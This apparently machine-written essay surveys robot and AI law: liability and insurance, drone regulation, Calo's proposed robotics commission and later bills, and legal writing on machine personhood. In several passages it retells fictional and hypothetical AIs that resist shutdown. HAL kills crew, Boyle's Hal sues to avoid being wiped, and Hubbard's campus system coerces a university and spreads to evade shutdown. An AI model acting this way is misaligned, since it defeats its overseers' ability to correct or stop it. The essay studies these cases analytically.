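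Asaro was less hopeful about strict liability. He expected it to work for products such as driverless cars, where profits were high enough for large companies to accept the risk, but to discourage hobbyists and open-source projects. He also thought the risk would be uncertain, while Vladeck was counting on a predictable cost. How predictable the cost is depends largely on whether insurers can price the risk. Hubbard warned that they would have no claims history for a new kind of robot, so insurance might be expensive at first or hard to get.

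### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability can reduce harm as well as pay for it, because a company that must pay for injuries has a reason to cause fewer of them. Suppose a company runs a delivery robot. The first trip of the day earns a profit of $50 and each further trip earns $5 less, so the tenth earns $5. Every trip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs the victim $180,000, an average of $18 a trip.

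If the company never pays for injuries, it will make all ten trips. Together, the last three earn it $30 but cost other people $54 on average. If it has to pay for every injury, it will stop after the seventh trip, which earns $20, because the eighth would earn only $15 and cost $18.

Strict liability produces this result even if no regulator knows what the trips are worth. A negligence rule might not, because a company that has already taken every reasonable precaution is not negligent and can keep making all ten trips without paying for the harm they cause.

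A company worth $1 billion might want to run a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payout is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million. It has a financial reason to go ahead if it expects to gain more than $10 million, even though the expected harm is 100 times as large. It would also refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the danger completely, because the precaution would save it only $10 million.

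Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Hubbard explained that the law makes every seller of a defective product liable partly so that the victim can find someone solvent. Vladeck's joint liability would also make more companies liable. Both rules would help, but if the companies were worth $5 billion in total, they could pay for only a twentieth of a $100 billion harm. Compulsory insurance would do more if insurers would cover the full amount, because the premium would then reflect the whole risk.

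Collecting damages requires a company with money to pay, someone able to sue, and a court able to hear the case and enforce its judgment. If a disaster stopped the courts from working, the company might pay nothing.

Compensating people after they are harmed requires a defendant who can pay and a working court. Car accidents usually meet both conditions, since each one injures a few people and most car makers are large. Asaro acknowledged that advanced AI might bring catastrophic risks that liability and insurance could not manage. Some lawyers later tried to solve this problem by changing the liability rules.

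### Nevada's definition of a driverless car

Rules made in advance do not depend on a company's ability to pay, but legislators have to define what the rules cover. Nevada had trouble with this in its 2011 law on driverless cars. According to Calo's 2014 paper on a federal robotics commission, the law defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term covered any use of artificial intelligence in place of a human operator.

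Nevada meant to regulate experimental vehicles, and its motor vehicle department went on to require two people in any car under test, one of them able to take control. Read literally, however, the state's definition would have imposed heavy obligations on ordinary cars with modern safety features. Cars already on sale routinely took over from the driver, for instance when a crash-avoidance system braked for a sudden obstacle.

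The legislature replaced the definition in 2013, and the new version excluded driver aids such as emergency braking and parking assistance unless they could drive the car without a person's active control or monitoring. That year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for car safety, published a five-level scale of vehicle automation. Electronic stability control was level 1. Google's car was level 3 because its driver still had to be available to take over. Level 4 was for cars that could drive a whole trip on their own.

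Calo blamed the mistake on a lack of expertise. The mistake did little lasting damage because commentators could compare the definition with cars already on the road and immediately see what was wrong.

### Drones, privacy and safety

Lawyers worried more about drones' cameras than about the injuries drones might cause. In *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst* (2011), Calo argued that American law did little to stop people from watching each other from the air. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court had allowed the police to look into a fenced backyard from an aeroplane without a warrant, because anyone flying past could have seen the yard and so the owner had no reasonable expectation of privacy there.

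Calo nevertheless thought that drones might eventually be good for privacy. Most modern surveillance is data collection by companies and governments, which people rarely notice and find harder to picture than a drone hovering outside a window. He compared drones to the cameras and gossip newspapers that had prompted Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write the 1890 article that founded American privacy law. He hoped that outrage about drones would lead people to demand better privacy law in general.

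He was partly right. Drones alarmed people enough that by 2013 states including Idaho and Illinois had passed laws limiting their use, but these laws left most other surveillance alone. Legislators also had to be careful about free speech, because taking photographs is often protected. Margot Kaminski argued in *Drone Federalism* (2013) that the states should experiment with privacy rules for civilian drones before Congress chose one for the whole country.

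The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided who could fly drones, and its main concern was safety. It issued permits case by case and until 2013 gave none for commercial flights. In December 2013 it chose six organisations to run test sites for research on how drones could share the sky with other aircraft. The agency acknowledged that people were worried about privacy and required the test sites to have privacy policies, but it did not want to write general privacy rules. More than 100 organisations and experts had petitioned for such rules in 2012. The FAA rejected the petition in November 2014, saying the issue was not an immediate safety concern.

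Even the FAA's power over drone safety was in doubt for a while. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam glider with a camera around the University of Virginia to make a promotional video. The FAA accused him of careless or reckless flying and demanded $10,000. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine because the FAA had no enforceable rule for model aircraft. For decades it had relied on voluntary guidelines, such as a request to stay below 400 feet. The judge added that, under the FAA's definition of "aircraft", its rules would also apply to paper aeroplanes.

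The FAA appealed, and in November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board ruled that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a pilot on board. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody had to decide whether he had invaded anyone's privacy by flying a camera low over a university campus, because the FAA had charged him only with flying dangerously.

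## What would the federal robotics commission proposed in 2014 have done?

In September 2014 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a paper in which Calo proposed a small federal office of engineers and lawyers to advise the rest of government about robots. The office would not make rules, at least at first, and it would not punish anyone.

Ryan Calo's 2014 proposal for a federal robotics commission opens with complaints that Toyotas were accelerating on their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated and found that floor mats could trap the pedal. Some experts also suspected the software, and Congress ordered a search for electronic causes. The agency had nobody who could analyze a modern car's software, so it asked NASA, which builds partly autonomous machines and sends them to other planets. In February 2011 NASA cleared Toyota's electronics.

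Calo thought it unwise to rely on this arrangement because NASA could not interrupt its work on Mars robots whenever a regulator had a question about a car. He did not mention that the Oklahoma jury had since found against Toyota despite the federal experts' opinion on the software, which evidently did not settle who should pay.

He also complained more broadly that government dealt with robots piecemeal. The car-safety agency had issued guidance on driverless cars, the FAA was planning for drones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved surgical robots. These agencies rarely shared what they had learned. Officials discussing driverless cars hardly mentioned drones, although both raise safety and privacy questions and make people uneasy.

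Congress had often created an agency when a new technology arrived. Radio led to the Federal Radio Commission, which later became the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and flight led to the FAA. These precedents only partly support Calo's proposal, because both agencies could make binding rules from the start and he did not want his commission to have that power.

### The mistakes Calo wanted to prevent

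Nevada's flawed definition of a driverless car was Calo's simplest example, because an engineer could have spotted the error quickly. Calo also worried about how people would react to driverless cars. He expected them to cause far fewer accidents overall, but also a few of a new kind. A robot might be better than any human at avoiding a shopping cart or a stroller, yet make the wrong choice when it encountered both at once. A human driver would hit the cart, or even a wall, to avoid the stroller. He imagined the headline "Robot Car Kills Baby To Avoid Groceries" and thought it could end autonomous driving in the United States, which would push road deaths back up.

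Calo blamed the FAA's slowness to address drone privacy on its inexperience with how people respond to robots. That explanation is doubtful. The agency knew from the 2012 petition that people were worried, and it left privacy alone because it saw its job as safety. Calo's criticism of the drone laws is more persuasive. They covered unmanned aircraft but not robots that climb the sides of buildings, robots that police throw through a window, or birds with cameras strapped to them, an old technique that was having a small revival.

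His third example was trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had studied high-speed trading for years and, in his view, was no closer to a solution than it had been just after the flash crash of 2010. He then imagined a program that learns to predict sudden rises in share prices. Traders give it data that look harmless, and it combines them with public information to infer something the law would treat as inside information. The traders don't understand how it reached its prediction. Since the SEC's rules apply only to a trader who is "aware" of the inside information, perhaps nobody has broken them.

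The artist Darius Kazemi had already built a simpler program that bought random things on Amazon and raised the same legal problem. If it bought something that was illegal where Kazemi lived, many criminal statutes would not apply to him, because they require intent. Only lawmakers could have closed this gap, though a robotics commission could have explained it to them.

A cognitive radio picks its own frequency and power from moment to moment, whereas most radios stay on a fixed frequency to avoid interfering with each other. It could use an emergency channel while nobody else is using it. This would fit more devices into the same airwaves, but a faulty radio could drown out an ambulance crew. A hacker might also give a radio in San Francisco a false location in the mountains of Colorado.

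The FCC had been considering the technology for ten years. Engineers at Berkeley, Microsoft and elsewhere thought that safeguards were feasible, including programs that would detect and punish misbehaving radios. Existing licence holders, and institutions such as the Navy, could reply that the risk was still too high. Calo wanted an agency with "deep expertise in emergent software phenomena" to help the FCC judge such claims. This is his best case for a commission, because the FCC had to choose between technical predictions from people with a stake in the answer, and a neutral engineer could have helped.

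Surgical robots were the one example in which an agency may have moved too fast. Some critics thought the FDA had approved robotic surgery too readily because the agency compared it to laparoscopy, in which surgeons operate through small cuts with long instruments. Judging by the malpractice suits, the problems came from the ways robotic surgery differs from laparoscopy. When a robot malfunctioned, the team had to finish the operation by hand, and the patient spent longer under anaesthetic.

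### A small office with six jobs

Calo imagined only a handful of staff at first: engineers, computer scientists and people who study how humans use machines, together with lawyers and policy experts. He hoped to attract people who would otherwise stay in industry or universities. They would get a decent salary and, as he pointed out in a footnote, the pleasure of telling people where they worked. He gave the commission six tasks:

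- Put federal money into basic robotics research.
- Attract skilled technologists who might not otherwise work for the government.
- Advise other federal agencies, such as the SEC on trading programs and the FDA on medical robots.
- Advise federal, state and local lawmakers.
- Bring together companies, officials, academics and campaign groups, from the United States and abroad.
- File briefs as a "friend of the court", an outsider who offers judges information, in cases that turn on complicated software and hardware.

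So few people could hardly have examined Toyota's code themselves. In that case, which opens the paper, they would probably have called NASA, though they would have known sooner what to ask. They would have been more useful to a state legislature with a draft bill or to a judge who had never seen a surgical robot.

He thought it would be "deeply inadvisable" to give the commission general powers of enforcement so early. He wrote that robots posed dangers but saw "nothing to suggest we need a series of specific rules about robots". He also rejected the precautionary principle, which he described as a default rule against using robots in particular settings.

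Calo proposed these limits because he feared that the United States might be overtaken by other countries, which he thought were investing more in robotics and in laws to support it. He admired the early decisions that had let the internet grow, such as protecting websites from liability for what their users post. But he accepted that the government had to be somewhat more cautious about machines that can injure people.

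### Did the country need another agency?

When Calo described the idea in public, people mostly answered, "We need another federal agency? Really?" He agreed that agencies can be inefficient and that the industries they oversee can capture them, but he considered this a general argument about government that had little to do with robots. He saw no reason for the country to stop creating agencies for new technologies.

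Calo had more sympathy for people who thought it was too early to regulate, and had himself proposed partial immunity for makers of open robots. But rules can also help an industry. Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it wanted to be sure they were legal.

A harder objection was that suitable offices already existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) knew about technical standards, and the Congressional Research Service advised Congress. The White House science office had for a time employed a leading roboticist, Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania. Calo conceded that these offices might be able to do the work in theory, but each had a narrow job, and he thought it would be awkward for one of them to start advising everybody. He added that if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want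 "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate it.

That last reason helps his critics. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a reply in the libertarian magazine Reason, predicted that the commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power, whatever Calo intended. It warned that they would hold back robots as, in its view, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had held back nuclear power. The comparison is loose, because the nuclear regulator, unlike Calo's proposed commission, could grant and refuse licences from the start. But Calo could not easily dismiss the prediction that the commission would grow, since he partly hoped it would.

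Frank Tobe, who published the trade newsletter The Robot Report, complained in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo had left out much of what the government was already doing. He listed the National Robotics Initiative, two groups of interested members of Congress, the White House's work on coordination, and a national roadmap for robotics. He thought these efforts were making slow progress and that working separately from them would waste an opportunity. The omission weakens Calo's case for putting the commission in charge of research money, but it matters less for his main argument, because none of these efforts was meant to advise courts or state legislatures.

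Tobe also insisted that nobody can regulate something they have not defined, and he cited a news story about robotics analysts who could not agree on what a robot was. But a vague definition does less harm in an advisory office than in a statute. Nevada's vague statutory definition put legal duties on the wrong cars, while an adviser with a vague remit might only answer a few questions meant for someone else.

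Andra Keay, who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, called a single central agency "insufficient" because robots would be used in almost every area of life and many bodies would have to govern them. But her recommendations in Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014) included a US robotics commission, a global think tank and perhaps a robotics division within NASA. Her view was closer to Calo's than her criticism suggests, since he would have left the existing regulators in place. She also asked whether lawyers were the right people to decide what robotics policy should cover, though she praised Calo for spending years talking to roboticists.

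### Are robots only computers?

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow doubted that such a commission would have anything to be expert in. In Boing Boing's *Robots and the law*, his response to Calo's draft article on cyberlaw, he suspected that a robot was just "a computer in a special case". If so, ordering that robots never do something means ordering that computers never run certain programs. He also thought many of the problems Calo had found in applying cyberlaw to robots were problems with cyberlaw in general, which he considered bad because self-interested industry lobbyists had crafted it.

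Doctorow developed the argument in an April 2014 column for The Guardian. In *Why I don't believe in robots* (2014), on his website Craphound, he wrote that the most important fact about a robot is the code running on it, "whether it is self-aware or merely autonomous".

Calo replied that robots act on the world physically, "or at least directly", and that courts treat physical harm differently from other harm, as the economic loss doctrine shows. Federal law protects Facebook from liability for much of what its users do, including through apps. Calo doubted that a court would give the same protection to a shop that sold a drone app if the drone then hurt somebody.

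Calo's examples show that American law distinguished between robots and computers in 2014, but not that it should. He had himself proposed giving robot makers a protection much like Facebook's. The following year, Balkin challenged the emphasis on physical robots on different grounds.

Calo's second reply was that the government would need the same experts even if robots were only computers. Computers were becoming more powerful and more able to act without a person stepping in, and few civilian officials understood them. This is the better defence of the commission, but it leaves little reason to call it a robotics commission.

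### General AI in the proposal

The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears about ten times in the paper, usually beside the word "robotics". It always refers to machines that existed or that somebody was trying to sell. The paper contains no discussion of human-level AI, superintelligence, or a machine that its owners cannot stop.

Calo wrote that the law did not know how to handle emergent behaviour that ranges "from benign, to useful, to potentially catastrophic". He most likely meant a financial catastrophe, although the sentence could be read as being about such a machine. It comes at the end of the passage on trading software, just after the flash crash and the hypothetical insider traders.

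Calo's account of emergence comes closer to the AI risk community's concerns. He valued systems that reach a known goal in a way nobody had thought possible. Kiva Systems, for example, organised Amazon's warehouses as no human would have, and Amazon liked the results so much that it bought the company. Researchers who worried about general AI feared the same ability in a far more capable machine, which might reach its goal in a way that people would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Calo discussed how surprising behaviour would affect legal ideas such as intent, but not what would happen as the machines became more capable.

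Neither Doctorow nor the writers in Reason and Robohub criticised him for this, although the subject was already being discussed. The short reply in Reason ended with a link to another article by the same writer, "Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?", but did not connect the two. Tobe mentioned "the threat of rampant AI" as material for science fiction thrillers, and complained that one headline about Calo's sober paper had joked about machine overlords.

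Congress never created the commission, so whether it could have taken up general AI later can only be guessed at. Its staff would have understood learning software, and Calo already wanted them to advise on trading programs, which have no bodies. Members of Congress could have consulted the commission when they began to worry about general AI. But if Congress had limited its remit to machines that act directly on the world, that might have excluded a program that answers questions.

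The commission's lack of power would have been a bigger problem. In each of Calo's five examples, it would have advised an agency or a legislature that already had authority over the machine. No federal agency had clear authority over a company training a general-purpose program on its own computers, so the commission could have done little more than advise Congress to create that authority. None of its six tasks would have let it demand information about an unreleased system, either.

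Calo also wanted the government to promote robotics and AI as an industry, and a commission doing that might have been slow to warn people about the industry's products. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. That split created the regulator that Reason complained about. A robotics commission would probably have noticed general AI sooner than Congress did, but it would have needed a new law to do much about it.

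### What became of the idea

Congress did not take up Calo's proposal. When the idea of a robotics commission returned in the 2020s, its main supporters were robot companies and members of Congress worried about foreign competition. In March 2025, the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, asked for a federal commission, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 presents national robotics strategy to U.S. Congress* (2025).

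That September, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed a 12-member National Security Commission on Advanced Robotics. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), would have added it to the annual defence bill. The commission's long list of topics included the ethical, legal and social effects of robots, but gave priority to those with military relevance.

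The main proposal of 2026 was civilian. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would set up an 18-member commission that would report to Congress and the president within two years and close 18 months later. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in February with one Democrat and one other Republican. In June, four senators, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), which has nearly the same provisions.

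Both bills would create an advisory body, as Calo had wanted. The House bill's definition of robotics includes machines that sense their environment, process what they sense and "are organized to act directly upon" it. This is close to Calo's wording, though engineers had used the idea before him. The commission would differ from his proposal in most other ways. Calo's staff would have answered questions from agencies and courts indefinitely, while this commission would write two reports and disband. It would study competitiveness, supply chains, investment and the workforce. Injuries and privacy are not on the list, although the commission could add other matters related to robotics.

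*America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites as a precedent for the plan the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the 2019 defence bill. That commission's final report in 2021 helped lead to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Supporters of the robotics bill include the robot makers Boston Dynamics and FANUC America.

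An existing office has taken on one of the six tasks Calo proposed for the commission. In March 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, brought together 100 people from more than 60 organisations to discuss AI and robotics, according to a House Science Committee briefing (2026).

Obernolte's bill moved slowly. It was on the agenda of a House hearing where the chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics testified (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *American Global Competitiveness at 250*). But it was not among the 12 bills scheduled for amendment and votes on 1 September (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026).

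Obernolte had also tried to create a commission through the defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), submitted to the House Rules Committee in June, would create a 12-member National Security Commission on Robotics and fund it with $2 million from the army's budget for ground robots. By submitting it, he was only requesting a vote on the amendment. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

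The House robotics bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Obernolte's separate AI bill, which a House panel advanced in June, would write the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre developed within NIST, one of the existing offices that Calo had thought less suitable than a new one. If both bills passed, Congress would get advice on robots and AI from separate bodies.

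## Did robotics lawyers ever write about human-level machines?

Yes, American legal scholars had been writing about machines as clever as people since the early 1990s, before We Robot began. They mostly asked whether such a machine could hold property, make contracts or claim constitutional rights. When they discussed whether anyone could stop it, they usually wrote only a sentence or two and used a film as the example. The main exception was Hubbard (2011). *Do Androids Dream?* has about five pages on how people might lose their place as the dominant species.

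### A machine that manages other people's money

Lawrence Solum, then a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles, thought philosophers' arguments about whether machines can think had become too abstract. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), he therefore asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, a question a court might have to decide.

A trustee looks after property for somebody else's benefit. In his story, a human trustee leaves more and more decisions to a program, until a person setting up a new trust decides not to appoint a human at all. He suggested three possible motives: human trustees charge a fee, they sometimes embezzle, and they sometimes insist on overriding the program and make bad investments.

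The third motive can also lead people to lose control of a machine, since they remove the human veto because using it keeps costing them money. Solum did not pursue this because he was interested in whether the program could do the job.

One objection was that a trustee who loses money through carelessness must repay it, and an AI owns nothing. He answered that an AI could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Theft was a harder problem because nobody can jail a program. He reasoned that if punishment exists to deter people, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring, which would be a reason to prefer it. He admitted that this answer was less convincing if punishment exists to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

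In a footnote qualifying a point about embezzlement, Solum allowed that a cleverer AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by gathering inside information from other AIs and breaking the securities laws. Calo imagined a similar trading program 22 years later. The footnote also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of a robot that burgles a neighbour's home to get at the power supply. The AI risk community later built a general argument on the same idea, that a machine with almost any goal would have a use for more resources.

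The better objection was that a program might lack the judgment a trustee needs. Suppose a trust tells its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A sensible human would stop buying, but a program might continue because the bonds looked like a bargain. A trustee must also be fair both to the person drawing an income now and to whoever gets the rest later, and must know when to settle a lawsuit.

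A careful lawyer could write a trust so simple that these problems rarely arose. But Solum found no legal category for a trustee fit only for simple trusts, so an AI would have to be competent to run complicated ones too. He thought a machine that passed the Turing Test would be more than competent enough. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine types answers to a questioner and tries to convince them that it is human.

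This is a good objection to an unintelligent machine, but it doesn't cover a trustee that fully understands the revolution and intends to use the money for its own purposes.

### Machines that ask to be free

Solum then imagined an AI that goes to court and argues that nobody may own it, because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. Its owner might reply that people own what they make. Solum rejected this reply because parents do not own their children, and scientists would not own a human they had built from DNA.

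The hardest objection to answer was that the machine might only be imitating a mind. If it could not experience its own life as good or bad, there would be no reason to give it rights for its own sake. He did not know how to settle whether an AI could be conscious, but he suggested that people would have good reason to believe it had a real mind if its behaviour and an understanding of its inner workings both pointed to one.

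He also considered what he called the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, that AIs might turn out to be smarter than people and effectively immortal, and might take over if they had legal rights. His example was *Terminator 2*, then a recent film. He found the argument difficult to take seriously because the danger seemed remote. He added that even if the danger were real, it would be no reason to withhold rights from AIs, since the solution would be "not to create them in the first place".

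Solum was right that withholding rights, such as the right to sue, would hardly restrain a machine that could overpower people. But somebody would have to forbid the machine's creation, define what was forbidden and catch anyone who built it anyway. These are legal problems, and Solum moved on after a single paragraph.

Nineteen years later, *Endowed by Their Creator?* by James Boyle of Duke University (Boyle 2011) opened with a story about an AI in court. Programmers evolve a system called Hal, generation by generation, until it can pass for human in conversation and wins a prize for doing so. Hal, who would rather look for new ways of factoring polynomials, then refuses to speak to his makers except in a manifesto that dismisses his performance as a fake and human beings as boring.

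Hal uses his internet connection to tell the FBI that he has been kidnapped. He also files for habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention, and asks a court to stop his makers from wiping him and starting again from a backup. He claims the prize money too, under a real contest rule that kept it in trust for any winning program that might one day be able to own it.

Boyle told the story as a civil rights case. An AI risk researcher might have told it as a warning, because the programmers aimed at one goal and got a machine with a different one, which then found a way to resist being switched off.

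Boyle considered whether courts could use the Turing Test to decide such cases. The test is simple, and it makes the judge ignore what the speaker looks like. The best-known argument against it comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The man seems to understand the conversation but doesn't. Turing had already pointed out that nobody can prove other people are conscious either. Boyle doubted that Turing's point would persuade five justices of the Supreme Court. If a machine asked why it should have to meet a higher standard of proof than humans do, he expected the answer in constitutional law to be that humans wrote the Constitution.

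When Boyle showed a draft to a group of distinguished jurists, several saw no hard question in it. Some thought that constitutional personhood belonged only to human beings born of a man and a woman. The jurists hesitated when somebody pointed out that corporations already had some of the rights of persons and that the definition would exclude a human clone, but Hal's pleas left them unmoved. DeLong, in *The Line*, quotes Boyle's later recollection that most of the professors and judges who read the piece were polite but took the topic for "the purest kind of science fiction". Rivard (2007) recalled a similar reception for his 1991 student article on constitutional personhood, when people on the law review thought he was "a bit nuts".

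The jurists could have given a better answer about corporations. As Solum had observed, a company's rights may stand in for those of its shareholders, so taking the company's property injures people. But Hal is asking for rights for himself. Even so, this answer does not remove the essay's moral worry, which is that Americans had also excluded slaves and women by definition and were later ashamed of it. Some states have since excluded AI in the same way, through what Liebman (2026) calls "nonpersonhood statutes".

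Boyle knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion and described it fairly. In one sentence on danger, he said that artificial beings may pose threats and traced the theme from Frankenstein to Skynet, the rogue computer network in *The Terminator*. In the next, he warned that repression might also breed violence, citing Toussaint L'Ouverture, who led the slave revolt in Haiti. Just treatment is the remedy if a machine rebels because people have enslaved it, but it would do nothing about a machine that was merely indifferent to people.

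### Software that makes contracts

Samir Chopra, the philosopher who presented Hubbard's draft at the first We Robot, focused on a more immediate problem. In 2011, he and the lawyer Laurence White published *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra calls it the first book-length legal theory for AI. Their 2004 conference paper, *Artificial Agents*, set out much of the groundwork for the book and began with shopping websites.

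A contract needs two parties who intend to agree. But a website can sell something without anyone at the company knowing, and the software cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. Lawyers usually avoided the difficulty by treating the program as a tool, like a telephone, so that its operator was bound by everything it did. Chopra and White expected this approach to become unfair as programs grew more independent.

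They suggested that a program could be a legal agent without being a person. Roman slaves had no legal personality, yet they could make contracts that bound their masters. In the same way, a company would have to honour the contracts its software made within the authority the company had given it.

Suppose an airline lets a program set fares between $100 and $900. The airline must honour a $120 sale, but if the program sells a seat for 12 cents, the result depends on how the law classifies the program. If it is only a tool, the airline probably has to honour that sale too, unless a court decides that no reasonable customer would have believed the price. If it is an agent, the airline can refuse because the sale was outside the program's authority, and the customer may have a claim only against whoever designed the software. If it is a legal person, the customer can sue the program, but can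 collect damages only if the program has money.

A writer on the legal blog Ratio Juris objected that ideas such as intention, autonomy and moral agency apply only to humans and, to a limited extent, other animals. *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"* (2012) quotes Chopra's reply that he refused to treat human intentionality and morality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order". The objection matters when deciding whether a machine deserves rights, but much less when a machine sells airline seats, because American contract law depends mainly on what the parties appear to intend.

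In 1999, Kerr doubted that people could agree to a contract they neither knew about nor could have predicted. Chopra and White replied that a program can be independent without being unpredictable, just as a good employee makes decisions alone and still behaves much as the employer expects. That is true, but their reply doesn't cover the software that interested Calo most, which was valuable because it did things nobody had predicted.

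They thought that full legal personhood might come later, as a practical choice. Lawmakers would ask whether the machines could manage money and respond to the threat of punishment, and whether the benefits of the change outweighed the drawbacks. The paper ends with a future society in which artificial agents "wield tremendous amounts of executive power", and where they saw nothing to gain from continuing to deny the agents personhood. It is odd to stop there without explaining how the machines got so much power or whether anybody could take it back.

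### Expert robots at We Robot

Chopra raised some of this at the first conference. Blogging from the University of Miami School of Law, he called it bizarre to suggest that robots were "just tools", and he saw little use in warnings about the android fallacy. He wrote that the robots of 2012 were not sophisticated enough to be people, but that there was no proof that future ones could not be.

Kerr and the philosopher Jason Millar presented a paper there, *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, about machines that outperform human experts. One of their examples was Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was then being trained in medicine. They focused mainly on robots whose unpredictability is "a feature and not a bug". They asked when such a robot counts as an expert, what should happen when it disagrees with a human colleague, and who should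 pay if it malfunctions.

Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly 95 per cent of the time and a doctor 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 185 times, and the program will be right in about three-quarters of those. A hospital with no other way to tell who is right should therefore follow the program every time. Its doctors would have no real power to correct the program, even though nobody intended to take that power away.

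The other example was Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines manage the world economy and quietly arrange setbacks for people who oppose them. By the time anyone works this out, humans can no longer regain control, and the robot expert Susan Calvin decides this is for the best. Kerr and Millar used the story to introduce the question of whether to give up "some control" to expert robots. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument about AI risk also begins with people handing over decisions for good reasons. But they followed the process to the point where nobody could reverse it, while Kerr and Millar turned to workplace disagreements and liability in their We Robot paper.

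J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who spoke on the same day, was the person at the conference most likely to discuss general AI. His book *Beyond AI* (2007) was about giving advanced machines a conscience. Asaro was the discussant for his paper, "Machine Agency: a Philosophical and Technological Roadmap". Such a roadmap could easily have covered loss of control, but neither the title nor We Robot's announcement, *J Storrs Hall on "Machine Agency"* (2012), mentions danger. The paper may therefore be an exception to the silence, but counting it either way would be a guess.

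In 2014 Kerr and Carissima Mathen, his colleague at Ottawa, presented a thought experiment called *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*. The University of Miami School of Law programme lists Balkin as the discussant. A robot on the Supreme Court belongs with the expert machines because it would make decisions that other people must accept. It would also have more power than Watson had, because unlike a patient, a litigant who loses in the Supreme Court cannot ask for a second opinion.

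### Four uses of HAL

The computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* appears in four of these works. Solum reprinted the scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel in which an astronaut pulls out HAL's circuits while HAL pleads for his mind, to make readers wonder whether a machine could be a victim. Boyle borrowed the name for his plaintiff. In a footnote, Hubbard cited a book about HAL as evidence that people had been far too optimistic about AI's progress.

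Vladeck retold the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey* at some length in his 2014 article on driverless cars. Two astronauts begin to distrust HAL, the ship's computer, and agree to shut him down if he turns out to be wrong about a faulty antenna. HAL reads their lips through a window. He kills one astronaut during a spacewalk, turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members and refuses to let the last astronaut back in, saying that the plan to deactivate him endangers the mission.

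HAL has a mission he cannot complete if he is switched off, so he acts first. Omohundro and Bostrom made a very similar argument about real machines. Vladeck instead drew a lesson about agency law, that at some point before the killings HAL "became an 'agent' of no one". He saw that this problem could arise even with machines that were not truly sentient, which many writers on the subject missed. But rules about who pays apply only after someone has died, and he did not discuss how the crew might have kept the ability to turn HAL off.

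The table sorts the works by the machine's main role. It omits Hall's paper and the one about the robot chief justice because their titles do not show how much of each paper is about danger.

| Work | Year | Main role of the machine | Discussion of a machine nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solum | 1992 | Trustee, then holder of rights | One paragraph, which calls the danger remote |
| Chopra and White | 2004 | Maker of contracts | None |
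| Hubbard | 2011 | Holder of rights | About five pages |
| Boyle | 2011 | Holder of rights | One sentence |
| Kerr and Millar | 2012 | Expert to defer to | Asimov's story, as an introduction |
| Vladeck | 2014 | Wrongdoer | HAL's killings, as a problem of who pays |

In most of these works the dispute ends up in court, and everyone involved is expected to obey the judge. Hal asks for an injunction, and the victims of a driverless car ask for damages. Neither scenario allows for a machine that ignores the court's order.

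### Hubbard's exception

Hubbard began by imagining that one morning every screen on a university campus shows a message from the computer system, saying that it is now a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers the university 70 per cent of its computing capacity in return for power and upkeep. Until the university agrees, no desktop computer will work unless its user disconnects it from the internet. Shutting the system down would be useless because it seems to have merged with large systems at other universities, government offices and businesses.

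He first asked whether the machine had a good claim. He proposed to give any artificial being the right to own itself if it had three capacities. First, it had to be able to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication. Second, it had to have a sense of itself and care about carrying out a plan for its life. Third, it had to be able to live in a community with other persons, at least on the basis of mutual self-interest.

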